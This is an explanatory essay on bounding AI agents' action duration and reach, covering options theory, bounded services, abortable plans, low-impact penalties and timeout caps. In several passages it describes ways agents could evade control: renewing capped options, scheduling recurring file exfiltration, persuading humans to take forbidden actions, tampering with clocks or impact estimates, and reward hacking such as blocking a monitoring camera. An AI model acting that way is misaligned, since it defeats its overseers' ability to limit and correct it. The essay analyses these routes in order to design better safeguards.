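# Limits on how long an AI agent's actions run and how far they reach, as a complement to limits on planning depth

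## What a macro-action is and why a planning-depth cap does not limit it

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. To keep an agent safe, people can limit how far ahead it plans. They can also limit how long each action runs and what it leaves behind. In a board game, the two kinds of limit are nearly the same because every action takes one turn. But a robot or software agent can make one choice that takes a second to carry out and another that takes a month, so limiting the number of choices does not limit how much time they take.

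### Looking several choices ahead

The usual mathematical model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. At each time step, the agent perceives the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. Agents built on large language models follow the same loop in text. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a paper on testing such agents with large sets of software tools, describes a model that reads a user's message or a tool's output and then writes its next action in a fixed format. The action can start a web search or run code.

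An agent plans when it predicts the results of several actions in a row before it commits to the first. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (He, Brunskill and Roy, 2014) describes a common planning method called forward search. The agent builds a tree that branches on each possible action, then on each observation that might follow, then on the next action, and so on to a fixed depth. It adds up the expected rewards from the tips of the tree back to the root, carries out the best first action, observes what happened, and builds a new tree. The depth limits how far ahead the agent weighs the effects of its choice, but not how long it keeps running, because it can replan indefinitely.

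A planning-depth cap limits how many successive choices an agent looks ahead when it plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a simple version, an agent that plans only N time steps ahead but acts forever. The paper lists three safety benefits. The agent never spends effort on new capabilities that would help it only after step N, which makes it easier for overseers to interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future have no immediate safety consequences. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

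Experiments give the idea some support. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shortened the horizon during training, which is similar to capping the search at run time. They rewarded each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judged it to be, but not for what happened later. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on better, held-out tests. With the short horizon, it earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. In a small grid world, a camera was supposed to end the episode once a box had dropped into a hole. Agents with longer horizons more often learned to block the camera and push two boxes into the hole.

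A longer planning horizon tends to make an agent more dangerous, but not always. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites earlier work in which an agent with a one-step horizon still had an incentive to influence people, and a suggestion that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. The paper also explains that a short horizon often helps because influencing a person usually takes several steps and lowers reward in the meantime, and the agent may not make up the loss within its horizon.

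### Options: choices that take time

A macro-action is a single choice by an agent that sets off many lower-level steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning its standard form of the idea, which they called an option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, I, which contains the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, π, the rule that picks each lower-level action while the option runs;
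- a termination condition, β, which gives for each state s the probability β(s), between 0 and 1, that the option stops there.

Their everyday example is a robot opening a door. The robot may start this option only where there is a door. The option's policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the robot detects that the door is open. A coding agent might have an option for repairing a program. The agent may start this option whenever a test fails. The policy is to read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again, and the option ends when every test passes.

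This definition doesn't require an option to end soon, or at all. The robot can keep turning the knob if the door is locked, and the coding agent can keep editing if two tests contradict each other. Sutton and colleagues allow for options that time out, but such an option must keep track of how long it has been running.

An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so a planner can handle long and short choices in the same way. For each option, it needs a model of where the option is likely to end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. The planner then does not have to reason about the steps in between. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of this field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe the gain as reducing hundreds of elementary steps to a handful of decisions.

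The number of choices in a plan therefore depends on how its steps are grouped. Sutton and colleagues show that two options carried out in sequence form a new option, so repeating this enough times turns a day's work into one choice. An agent can also learn to group steps. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes an agent that finds a good sequence of steps by search, then retrains its language model to produce the whole sequence in one step. Osogami raises this as a difficulty for rules that measure computation, but it is just as much a problem for a rule that counts choices.

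### Depth times duration

Suppose a planner looks D choices ahead and each choice can run for at most a time d. The plan then covers at most D × d. Five choices of up to one second each cover at most five seconds. If each choice can take up to two hours, the same five choices can cover ten hours, 7,200 times as long, without exceeding the planning-depth cap. If even one available choice can start a process that never ends, d has no finite value and the cap does not limit how long the plan runs.

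Engineers have a good reason to make d large, because search takes a lot of computation. According to He et al., a planner with A possible actions and a horizon of H steps has A^H action sequences to compare, and using macro-actions of L steps each reduces the exponent to H/L. For example, four actions over a horizon of twelve steps give 4^12, or about 16.8 million, sequences, while four macro-actions of four steps each cover the same horizon with 4^3, or 64. Branching on observations adds to both counts, and macro-actions do not by themselves reduce it. Macro-actions are designed to let a shallow search cover a long stretch of time, which is what a planning-depth cap was meant to prevent.

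The safety benefits of a planning-depth cap shrink as macro-actions get longer. An agent that plans five one-second steps ahead has no reason to start a project that pays off after eight hours. If each step is instead a two-hour option, five of them cover ten hours, and the project fits inside the plan. An overseer might have noticed something odd in the third hour, but that hour may pass within a single option, while the agent makes no new choice.

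Under the training rule that Farquhar and colleagues study, rewards beyond the horizon do not influence the agent's choice, and neither do penalties, which are negative rewards. A planner with a five-second horizon therefore has no motive to cause harm that arrives tomorrow, but it also has no motive to avoid it, and it can cause such harm by accident if it takes an action that starts a long process.

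Farquhar and colleagues recognize that their method depends on the size of a step. They write that most settings have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request, and that a step must be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They say that steps might still be long for a weak agent, but that the constraint may be severe for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how severe. The natural step is not always small, since a single web request can place an order or launch a thousand rented computers.

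### Duration and reach

Duration is the time a macro-action takes from start to finish. Reach is the set of effects it has in the world, including those that continue after it ends. Suppose an agent runs a script that schedules a computer to copy certain files to an outside server every night. The script finishes in one second, but the nightly job will keep running indefinitely, even after the agent has shut down and its owner has forgotten the task. Commercial coding agents can routinely schedule recurring work.

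Actions that run for a long time but have almost no reach are also common. One example is a simulation that runs for two weeks on an isolated machine and writes one number to a file.

An agent can also extend its reach through other people. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes an agent that is forbidden to take a certain action but allowed to send email, and that emails someone outside the organization and persuades them to take the action instead. Because sending the email takes only an instant, no limit on how long the agent's own actions run would account for what the recipient does next.

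### Five restrictions on the action itself

If planning depth is the wrong thing to limit, or limiting it is not enough, the alternative is to restrict what a single choice may do. Proposals for doing this take five main forms.

- A duration cap is a limit on how long one macro-action may run before it must end. Klissarov and colleagues describe the simplest version, a clock that forces an option to stop after a maximum number of steps.
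- A check-in is a point at which the agent must stop and get a fresh decision from a person or a supervising program. OpenAI suggests that agents periodically "time out" until a human has reviewed and reauthorized them.
- An interruptible skill is a macro-action that someone can stop partway, leaving the world in an acceptable state. OpenAI's example is an agent that someone switches off after it has sent two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. A script prepared beforehand could warn those two people that the meeting may not take place.
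- A ban on self-renewing processes forbids the agent to start anything that arranges its own continuation, for example by scheduling or copying itself.
- A reversibility requirement lets an agent take an action unaided only if someone can undo its effects. A large payment that the bank cannot recall would need a person's approval.

The one-second script shows why no one should rely on a single restriction. It satisfies any duration cap. It gets past a check-in unless the reviewer reads the script and understands what the scheduler entry does. A reversibility requirement might allow it because anybody can delete the entry, though deleting it won't bring back files that have already been sent out. Only the ban on self-renewing processes directly addresses it.

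Duration caps have their own weakness, renewal, in which the agent starts the same macro-action again as soon as the time limit ends it. Under a ten-minute cap, a two-hour task runs in twelve stretches with eleven check-ins between them. If each check-in takes a person three minutes, that person spends 33 minutes reviewing. A one-minute cap would mean 119 check-ins and almost six hours of reviewing for two hours of work.

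A manager facing this much review time will want to make renewal automatic. That would take none of the person's time, but it would also remove the protection, because the agent could run for any length of time in ten-minute pieces. Hurried approval also weakens the protection, though less severely. At ten seconds per check-in, the eleven reviews take less than two minutes, and OpenAI warns that people who must quickly approve many decisions lose the ability to consider each one properly. The effect of a duration cap depends mostly on which person or program decides whether to renew, and on what they check before deciding.

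### Specification, enforcement and cost

Three questions apply to each of these restrictions. Can people state the limit precisely enough to tell when an agent has exceeded it? What stops the agent at the limit, and does that still work if the agent would do better by going on? What useful work does the limit prevent or slow down?

Osogami's proposal for regulating agents shows how the tests work. Regulators would cap the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a person steps in, so the timing of check-ins would depend on the number of actions rather than elapsed time. They would raise the cap gradually, allowing T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

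Osogami concedes that the length of a sequence depends on what counts as an action, which could be everything the AI does or only what has tangible outside effects, such as calls to other software or dealings with people. Developers would define the permitted actions and how to count them, then submit the definitions to a regulator. The party with the strongest interest in a low count would therefore decide how much can be packaged as one action. Osogami's main safeguard is that every permitted action should be acceptable when taken singly in normal circumstances, which in effect limits each action's reach before any counting. A limit on time avoids having to define an action, but it requires a definition of time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that any working definition of time may be open to manipulation, for instance by an AI that finds a way to stop and start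 its own internal clock.

Osogami suggests that the agent could enforce the cap by counting its own actions and shutting down when it reaches the limit, which would be built into its objective. Osogami acknowledges that malicious users could find technical loopholes, relies on legal penalties to deter them, and lists how to make agents halt reliably as an open question. A more cautious design would keep the count in a separate program that the agent cannot alter.

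Limits on planning and limits on actions both have drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive form of short-horizon training might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term, which would rule out many of the uses people want them for. Limits on actions leave the agent free to plan, but they take up reviewers' time, interrupt work and prevent people from delegating some tasks. Osogami expects the action cap to slow the growth of autonomous capabilities, and writes that this is intended.

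## Bounded services and abortable plans

Designers can limit the tasks an AI agent takes on, rather than timing its actions one by one. Two proposals of this kind are meant for systems far more capable than any human expert. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wants such systems to perform tasks that end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, describes plans that people can call off partway through with little lasting effect on the world.

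### What each bound excludes

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program, and typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In Drexler's standard example, a translation system takes in one text, returns another, and is finished. Teaching it chemistry and history would improve its translations but would not give it anything else to do.

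Bounding results means limiting the system's objective to one deliverable, so that effects elsewhere or later add nothing to its score. This matters because the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, gather resources and become more intelligent, since these help with nearly everything. Drexler replies that the argument applies to goals that concern the indefinite future, and that gathering power would be wasted effort for a task that ends this afternoon.

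A system can still need enormous resources to achieve a small result. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system could try to play the best possible chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A bound on resources prevents this by limiting the computation, information and equipment the system gets. Developers can enforce the bound from outside the system. A program with no network connection can't rent more computers, whatever its objective, and a component can't pass on information it never received. Drexler also suggests setting the price of computation above its real cost during a system's development, which would leave little capacity for planning anything beyond the task.

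A time limit rules out strategies that pay off after the deadline. If developers also clear the system's memory between tasks, the system cannot build on one task in the next. Drexler notes that clearing memory is easier with machines than with people, because a computer's memory is a separate part that its operators control.

Even with these limits, a system with a bounded objective can cause distant harm by accident, like the short-horizon planner in the previous section. Drexler would therefore add a penalty for unintended effects that people care about, estimated by a model that has learned from large bodies of text what people approve and disapprove of. Stronger optimization should then reduce side effects, to the extent that the penalty captures what people mind.

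### How services could match a general agent

Drexler argues that a collection of narrow services, such as translation, driving and chess, could handle any job if it also included services that develop new ones. In his account, an intelligence is general if it can acquire new abilities. In software, acquiring an ability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change itself. Building that system is a bounded task, with a given amount of computing and an acceptable delivery date. A pool of development services could therefore supply whatever ability a client asks for, without any single system having every ability or a goal of its own that outlasts the job.

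Drexler applies the idea to medical research. He argues that cancer research consists of many tasks. Some people develop techniques, others run experiments, model cells, manage projects or allocate money, and the law requires human oversight at several of these points. AI systems could take over the technical jobs one at a time, without any of them having "cure cancer" as its objective. This is his reply to other researchers' warning that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people to experiment on.

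Drexler's evidence that specialists can do the work of a generalist is suggestive but not conclusive. Companies accomplish things that no employee could do alone. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which came to specialize during training. But engineers didn't assign the experts their specialties, and they trained them together as one system. The network shows that dividing labor is efficient, but it doesn't show that the parts will have limits that people understand. One reader, commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, wished that Drexler would say more about how structured workflows could replace agents. The 2019 report offers an architecture for this, but no working example on the scale it describes.

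### Switching off the AI that painted the car

Drexler has long favored nanotechnology that works like a factory, placing atoms precisely, over tiny machines that copy themselves. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example of the self-copying kind, in which an AI told to paint a car pink starts by building replicating nanomachines. If the AI has a shutdown button and does not resist its use, events could run as follows.

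1. The AI builds the first machines and gives each one instructions for copying itself and for painting.
2. The machines start to make copies. They need no further signals from the AI.
3. An operator presses the button. The AI suspends itself and takes no further action.
4. The machines keep copying and painting, because nothing in their instructions depends on whether the AI is running.

The shutdown has worked perfectly, but it has stopped only the AI's own actions, and their effects continue. The nightly file transfers in the previous section would also continue after a shutdown.

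Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if people can readily switch it to having very low net impact on the world. Formally, let the plan's steps be a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and let bₜ be the abort subplan available after step t. The plan is abortable if, for every t, carrying out the steps up to aₜ and then bₜ has a small total impact. In the example, the AI would build into each machine a self-destruct mechanism that every copy would inherit. On the abort command, all the machines would quietly destroy themselves, with almost no further action by the AI.

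The AI has to prepare the abort before it releases the first machine, because afterwards it might have to find and disable every copy, including copies of copies that it never built. The requirement also rules out some useful plans because they have no good abort. For example, a system can't take back a warning once the public has read it, so a strict rule would prevent it from issuing one.

### Defining low impact

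An abortable plan must leave little impact behind, so the definition is only as precise as the word "impact". The fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice shows why people want a concept of low impact. An apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom keeps pouring after the cauldron is full, and his attempt to stop it produces more brooms and a flood. An AI could do the same without malice. If its only goal is for the cauldron to be full, another bucket makes success slightly more certain, and the goal gives it no reason to avoid a flood. A low-impact system would fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible.

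Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to turn this into mathematics. The system maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They put a ceiling on u that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that no extra success can pay for a huge impact.

R is measured by comparison with a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. To make that world a real possibility, the "on" signal would pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The comparison uses millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability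 of any combination of these facts. The hope is that a system can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

The first difficulty is that every action changes the future. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a very close election. They want to count this as low impact, because many small things could also have tipped the election and the AI did not foresee it. But if only foreseeable changes count, the measure depends on how much the system can foresee. A more capable version would foresee more consequences of the same action, so a penalty tuned on a weaker system could affect it differently.

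It is also hard to say which changes should count as impact. If a system paints a car pink, the owner will notice the color, as intended. If the paint consists of nanomachines that keep multiplying, the result is a disaster. Both are consequences of completing the task, and separating them seems to require judging which consequences are good, which the concept of low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Penalizing every departure from the comparison world also has perverse results. A system that cured cancer could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure.

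Then someone has to choose μ. In an invented version of the car example, where doing nothing scores zero, painting carefully by hand has u = 0.99 and R = 0.01, while using nanomachines has u = 0.999 and R = 1. Careful painting is the best choice for any μ between about 0.01 and 99. But if news of an AI painting a car spreads and affects politics and research, so that even careful painting has R = 0.995, no value of μ makes it the best choice. As the operators lower μ from a high setting, the system does nothing until μ falls just below 1, then switches directly to nanomachines. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump and say that in many cases there may be no safe setting.

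One proposal is to exclude a chosen output, such as a message to the operators, from the penalty. The system can then do something useful, but the penalty no longer covers what people do after reading the message. Its proponents acknowledge that this can be very dangerous.

A low-impact penalty is also harder to enforce than Drexler's bound on resources, because the system calculates the penalty R from its own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that if the system modified the part of itself that makes those estimates, the penalty might no longer restrain it.

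### Effects that the abort plan misses

An abort subplan can reverse only the effects that the system has predicted. Suppose a trillion nanomachines are at work when the abort command arrives, and one in a million has a copying error that disables its self-destruct mechanism. A million machines survive. If they can still replicate, and their number doubles every hour, there will be about a trillion again in twenty hours. A second abort command would do nothing, because the new machines inherit the error.

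One can reply that the system needs to understand only what it has built, which is much easier than predicting everything its actions might cause. It could also test the abort on a small, sealed batch. That would reveal common failures, but a batch of a thousand machines would probably not contain a one-in-a-million error.

A better reply is that a low-impact system would choose a brush over replicating machines, so there would be little to abort. That is true, but the system would use the same model of the world to choose the plan and to prepare the abort. If the model omits that the machines also digest rubber, the plan will look harmless and the abort won't account for ruined tires. People or separate programs that check the plan using other information offer some protection, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

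### When bounded tasks add up

Suppose a program runs a company by dividing the work into ten-minute tasks. Each task has a small budget, ends on time and returns a report, which the program uses to choose the next task. After a year it has completed more than 52,000 tasks, and nobody has approved a year-long project. This resembles the renewal problem from the previous section, except that each task is new, so a rule against repeating the same action would not apply.

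The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), soon after Drexler's report appeared. He accepts that developers can keep many individual services bounded, but doubts that they can do so for the overseer, the service that combines the others to carry out large plans. The overseer would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning ability, and it would probably have to run for as long as its plans did. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, and Drexler's report does treat choosing, supplying and monitoring services as bounded tasks.

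That answer is incomplete, because a chain of bounded tasks can go on forever. A limit on the whole job, shared by every subtask, would help. If a client's request comes with ten hours of computing and a Friday deadline, ten thousand subtasks still have only ten hours between them and must finish by Friday, provided that none can obtain resources elsewhere or start work that outlives the request. Accounting software can enforce this for computing time and money, because the amounts each subtask uses can be added up.

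Several AIs can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, that help to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one, and each assumes that the other is switched off. Either coordinate alone has almost no impact, since the laser would miss, but together they save the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein devised this as a way to get large benefits from cautious systems, but a harmful project could be divided up in the same way. They recognize that many low-impact AIs might have a large combined impact, and suggest making each one indifferent to the others. They say this patches one problem but doesn't prove that no others remain.

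Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that people could use services to build such agents, and that researchers need to study how agent-like behavior might emerge from services working together. His bounds make each service easier to control, but someone still has to limit how long the combined system runs and how far its actions reach.

### What people want from agents

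A shared limit depends on a client asking for something finite, and Ngo expects competition to work against this. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice only adds delay, so he expects companies to remove such people, which may leave a system with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Ngo also argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. His example is writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, which required keeping an overall impression of them in mind and revising it as he went. He can't see how separate services would share that work. He concludes that powerful services are hard to make safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

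Drexler replies that speed matters less in strategy than in missile defense or financial trading, where instant decisions are rewarded. He argues that a system that can make excellent long-term decisions can also offer its users excellent options, and that they have time to choose. This is a good reason for leaders to keep the final say, but it gives less reason to expect that they will read the options carefully. It also doesn't apply to the many small decisions that people are glad to hand over.

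He found the practical incentives for building general, self-improving agents surprisingly weak, though he expected someone to build them anyway unless others prevented it. Some evidence about demand for more modest open-ended agents appeared in early 2026. In January the newsletter Exponential View (2026) reported that OpenClaw, an agent created by a solo developer, had drawn tens of thousands of downloads within days. In February the newsletter's writer described living with an always-on agent for a couple of weeks, during which it cleared a backlog of tasks that would otherwise never have been done (Exponential View, 2026). Downloads don't show how long people leave an agent running, and one enthusiastic user is weak evidence about other people. Still, people took up an open-ended assistant quickly once it was easy to get.

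Drexler's expectation of many interacting systems rather than one dominant machine fits today's AI better. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) describes an internet that is becoming an ecology of people, data-collecting programs and AI agents. But Drexler also expected efficiency to strip away abilities that a task doesn't need, and wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A single language model can now translate a letter, plan a route and write software. In June 2025, Drexler wrote in *AI Prospects* that even being a generalist becomes a specialized role. That may describe how companies use these models, but with it Drexler gives up the idea that a system's narrow abilities will keep it within bounds. The limits now have to come from the software that controls the model's tools, budget and running time.

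An always-on assistant shows how much those outer limits matter. Each errand it runs can look like one of Drexler's services, with a clear result and a natural end, but the assistant itself has no end date and can keep taking on errands for as long as its owner leaves it running. The owner could give it an expiry date and a total budget, but it would then lose some of the constant availability that makes it attractive.

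## Timeouts and interruption in reinforcement learning

The owner of an always-on assistant could set a time after which each errand must stop. Reinforcement-learning theory is useful for studying such a limit because every option has an explicit stopping condition. A designer can change that condition and calculate the effect on the agent's reward. The calculations support stopping early when the agent gains from it, but they also show how easily an agent can get around a time limit if it would rather continue.

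### A timeout needs a clock

The simplest options, called Markov options, make their decisions from the current state alone, so they can't time out. If the robot that opens doors meets a locked one, the state after three seconds of turning the knob is the same as after three hours, with the hand on the knob and the door shut. The termination condition β(s) depends only on the state, so it gives the same chance of stopping both times.

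A designer could make the robot give up at random. With a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, the option lasts ten steps on average, but about one run in 200 goes past fifty steps, and there is no maximum length.

A firm limit requires what Sutton and colleagues call a semi-Markov option, whose decisions can depend on everything that has happened since it started. Its stopping condition can then be "the door is open, or 100 steps have passed", which is easy to state and check. But its decisions can't depend on anything that happened before it started, so if the robot times out after 100 steps and immediately tries the knob again, the clock restarts at zero.

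### Valuing a choice of uncertain length

A planner that compares short options with long ones has to allow for delay. The usual method is a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, which makes a reward that arrives k steps later worth γᵏ times as much. For an option o that starts in state s, the planner needs the expected discounted reward along the way, r, and a weight for each state s′ where the option might end:

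p(s′) = Σₖ P(s′, k) γᵏ.

Here P(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in s′ after exactly k steps. The value of choosing the option is

Q(s, o) = r + Σ p(s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible end states and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing again.

Suppose an option takes a robot to a charging station worth 100 points. Half the time the robot arrives after two steps and half the time after ten, with no reward on the way. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the option is worth (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.349) × 100, or about 58 points. The planner can compare this with the value of any other option without knowing how long the next trip will take.

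With a five-step cap, the slow trips would end in a corridor, so the planner would need a value for being in the corridor. Adding a cap to an option mathematically creates a new option, and the planner needs a new model of it.

Some agents maximize their average reward per step instead of discounting future reward. For these agents, *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) adds the option's expected duration to the model. For each step the option is expected to take, the planner subtracts the agent's average reward per step from the option's reward. If that average is one point, an option that earns 15 points in 20 steps is a poor choice unless it ends in a valuable state. Wan and colleagues assume that every option has a finite expected duration, which excludes processes that never end.

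### When stopping early pays

In the basic scheme, an agent follows each option until it ends and only then chooses again. The agent can't change course partway, even if it reaches states where the option has become a bad choice. Klissarov and colleagues call this drawback "commitment".

Sutton and colleagues studied an agent that reconsiders its current option at each step. The agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the option, with V(s), the value of choosing again under its usual policy, and ends the option if Q(s, o) is lower. They proved in their interruption theorem that this never lowers the agent's expected return from any state, and strictly raises it from every state where there is some chance that the agent will interrupt an option.

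The proof has two steps.

1. Let the agent use the rule during its next option only, and then go back to finishing every option. If the rule never applies during that option, nothing changes. If it does apply, the agent gets V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). On average, it can't lose.
2. This holds from any starting state, including the state where the next option ends. The agent can therefore use the rule during the following option as well, then the one after that, and so on. In the limit it uses the rule all the time, and no extension of the rule has lowered its return.

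In their main example, an agent crosses a two-dimensional map in moves of length 0.01. The map has seven landmarks, each with an option that takes the agent straight to it from anywhere within a certain distance. The best plan that finishes every option takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns toward the next landmark as soon as that is better, cuts the corners and arrives in 474 steps. The shortest route takes 425. Interruption saves 126 of the 175 steps lost by traveling from landmark to landmark. It needs no new planning, because the agent only compares values it has already calculated.

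The gain can be larger when stopping and starting take time. In another of their examples, the agent pushes a mass along a line with two options, each of which brings the mass to rest at a target. If the agent finishes the first option before starting the second, the mass nearly stops halfway and the trip takes more than 200 steps. Interrupting the first option shortens the trip to 121 steps.

The rule also works on problems that are too large to plan step by step. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues simulated an aircraft that had to observe several sites under changing clouds and return before its fuel ran out. Planning with options that fly to a site reduced the problem from about 24.3 billion state-action pairs to 874,800 state-option pairs. Over 100 simulated missions, the aircraft earned significantly more reward with interruption than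 when it finished every option. Wan and colleagues later proved the theorem for agents that maximize average reward, and saw the same kind of improvement in a simulated four-room building.

The theorem assumes that the agent's values are correct. An agent that underestimates the value of continuing will abandon options it should finish. In preliminary tests with the aircraft, roughly learned values worked almost as well as exact ones, but those tests covered only one simulated task.

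### What a cap does to an agent that would rather continue

Under the interruption rule, the agent decides when to stop based on its own expected reward. If the reward function rewards copying files to an outside server, the rule makes the agent better at copying files. An overseer's cap adds control only by ending options that the agent would not have dropped itself, including ones it values more than any alternative. The theorem does not cover those cases, and the agent may well earn less reward in them.

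Ending an option doesn't keep the agent from choosing it again, however. Suppose an agent always picks the option with the highest value and drops a running option whenever another becomes better. Suppose also that choosing takes no time and carries no penalty, and that one of the agent's options, o, is a Markov option. The agent can restart o from any state in which o might still be running, an assumption Sutton and colleagues consider natural for Markov options. Now a cap ends o after 100 steps, in some state s.

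- The agent had not dropped o, so no other option has a higher value in s.
- The actions and stopping chances of o depend only on the state, so starting o in s is worth exactly as much as continuing it would have been.
- The agent therefore chooses o again, provided that it stays with o when there is a tie. It behaves as it would have without the cap.

The same thing happens 100 steps later. Every option in the agent's log would respect the cap, but the robot would behave as if there were no cap. Lowering the cap to ten steps, or even one, would not change its behavior. If the agent recalculates its values to account for the cap, it may find a different plan, but only one that earns at least as much reward, because renewing options without penalty lets it do everything it could do before.

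An overseer can make the cap effective by forbidding the agent to restart the option for some time. The option's own clock resets at every start, so something outside the option has to keep track of the ban. The ban must also cover close substitutes, or a robot with separate options for turning the knob with its left and right hands could alternate between them.

Penalizing an agent for renewing an option is a weaker limit than letting a person or a separate program refuse the renewal, because a refusal holds however much the agent would gain. The agent will accept a penalty whenever it expects to gain more than it loses, so the penalty prevents only the renewals with the smallest expected gain. If the penalty applies to every new choice of option, it may not discourage renewal at all, because once the cap ends an option, the agent incurs the penalty whether it renews that option or switches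 to another.

Sometimes a cap prevents an action from finishing only because a restart loses progress. Suppose an upload takes 15 minutes and starts from the beginning each time. Under a ten-minute cap it will never finish, and an agent that keeps retrying will use bandwidth indefinitely without delivering the file. If the server keeps the partly uploaded file, the next attempt can continue from there and the cap makes little difference. The cap's effect therefore depends on how the software saves progress, not on whether the upload is safe.

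### The price of short options

In practice, choosing does take time. A program uses computing time to compare its choices, and a check-in uses a reviewer's time. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) calls this the deliberation cost. In its simplest model, the agent incurs no penalty for following an option, but incurs a penalty of η each time an option ends and it has to choose again.

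Suppose an option continues after each step with probability κ. Its expected duration, with later steps discounted by γ, is 1/(1 − γκ). Spreading η over that duration gives a cost per step of (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, the costs are:

| Chance of continuing, κ | Average length in steps, undiscounted | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | η |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.505η |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.109η |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.020η |

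Moving from one-step actions to options that average ten steps removes 89% of the burden, and lengthening them to 100 steps removes only another nine percentage points. An overseer who limits an agent to options of about ten steps therefore loses little if η is a fraction of a second of computing, but if η is several minutes of a person's attention, the remaining 0.109η per step is still heavy.

### Why learned options shrink

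An agent can learn when to end its options instead of relying on a designer's stopping conditions. A standard method, the option-critic architecture, adjusts the chance of stopping according to the advantage of the current option,

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

The method makes stopping less likely where the advantage is positive, meaning that continuing is better than choosing again, and more likely where it is negative.

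An agent that always picks the best option can choose the current one again without penalty, so continuing never has a positive advantage over choosing afresh in any state. Learning can therefore push the agent towards stopping but not towards continuing. In Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments without a deliberation cost, the chance of stopping quickly rose to 100%, and every option lasted a single step.

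Adding a deliberation cost replaces A(s, o) with A(s, o) + η, which encourages the agent to learn to end an option only where choosing again is better by more than η. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent trained with this cost kept its options for long stretches and ended them at intersections, where it had a decision to make.

Scores also improved at the best settings. Amidar rose from 512 to 880, Asterix from 1,950 to 8,700 and Hero from 2,625 to 20,100, while Breakout rose only from 395 to 430. But the results were erratic. Hero's score was zero at one setting, and Breakout's fell to 182 at another. The right value of η depends on the size of the rewards in each game, so designers can't use one value for every task.

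*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed η with a cost that the agent learns for each combination of state and option, so designers do not have to choose a number. This makes oversight harder, because the typical length of an option now depends on a learned function, and an overseer has to run the agent and measure how long it commits to an option.

The interruption theorem covers one round of changes to the stopping conditions. In *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014) studied a planner that applies the interruption rule repeatedly and updates its values each time. They proved that this process converges to the best result available from changing when the original options end. But it also tends to break long options into shorter and shorter ones, which removes much of the speed that options were meant to provide.

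Their remedy is to interrupt an option only if

Q(s, o) < V(s) − ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps that the option has been running and ρ(t) is a penalty that doesn't increase with t. The gain from switching has to exceed the penalty. They also turn off the penalty wherever the previous round already ended the option, because otherwise the planner could switch back and forth between two sets of options forever.

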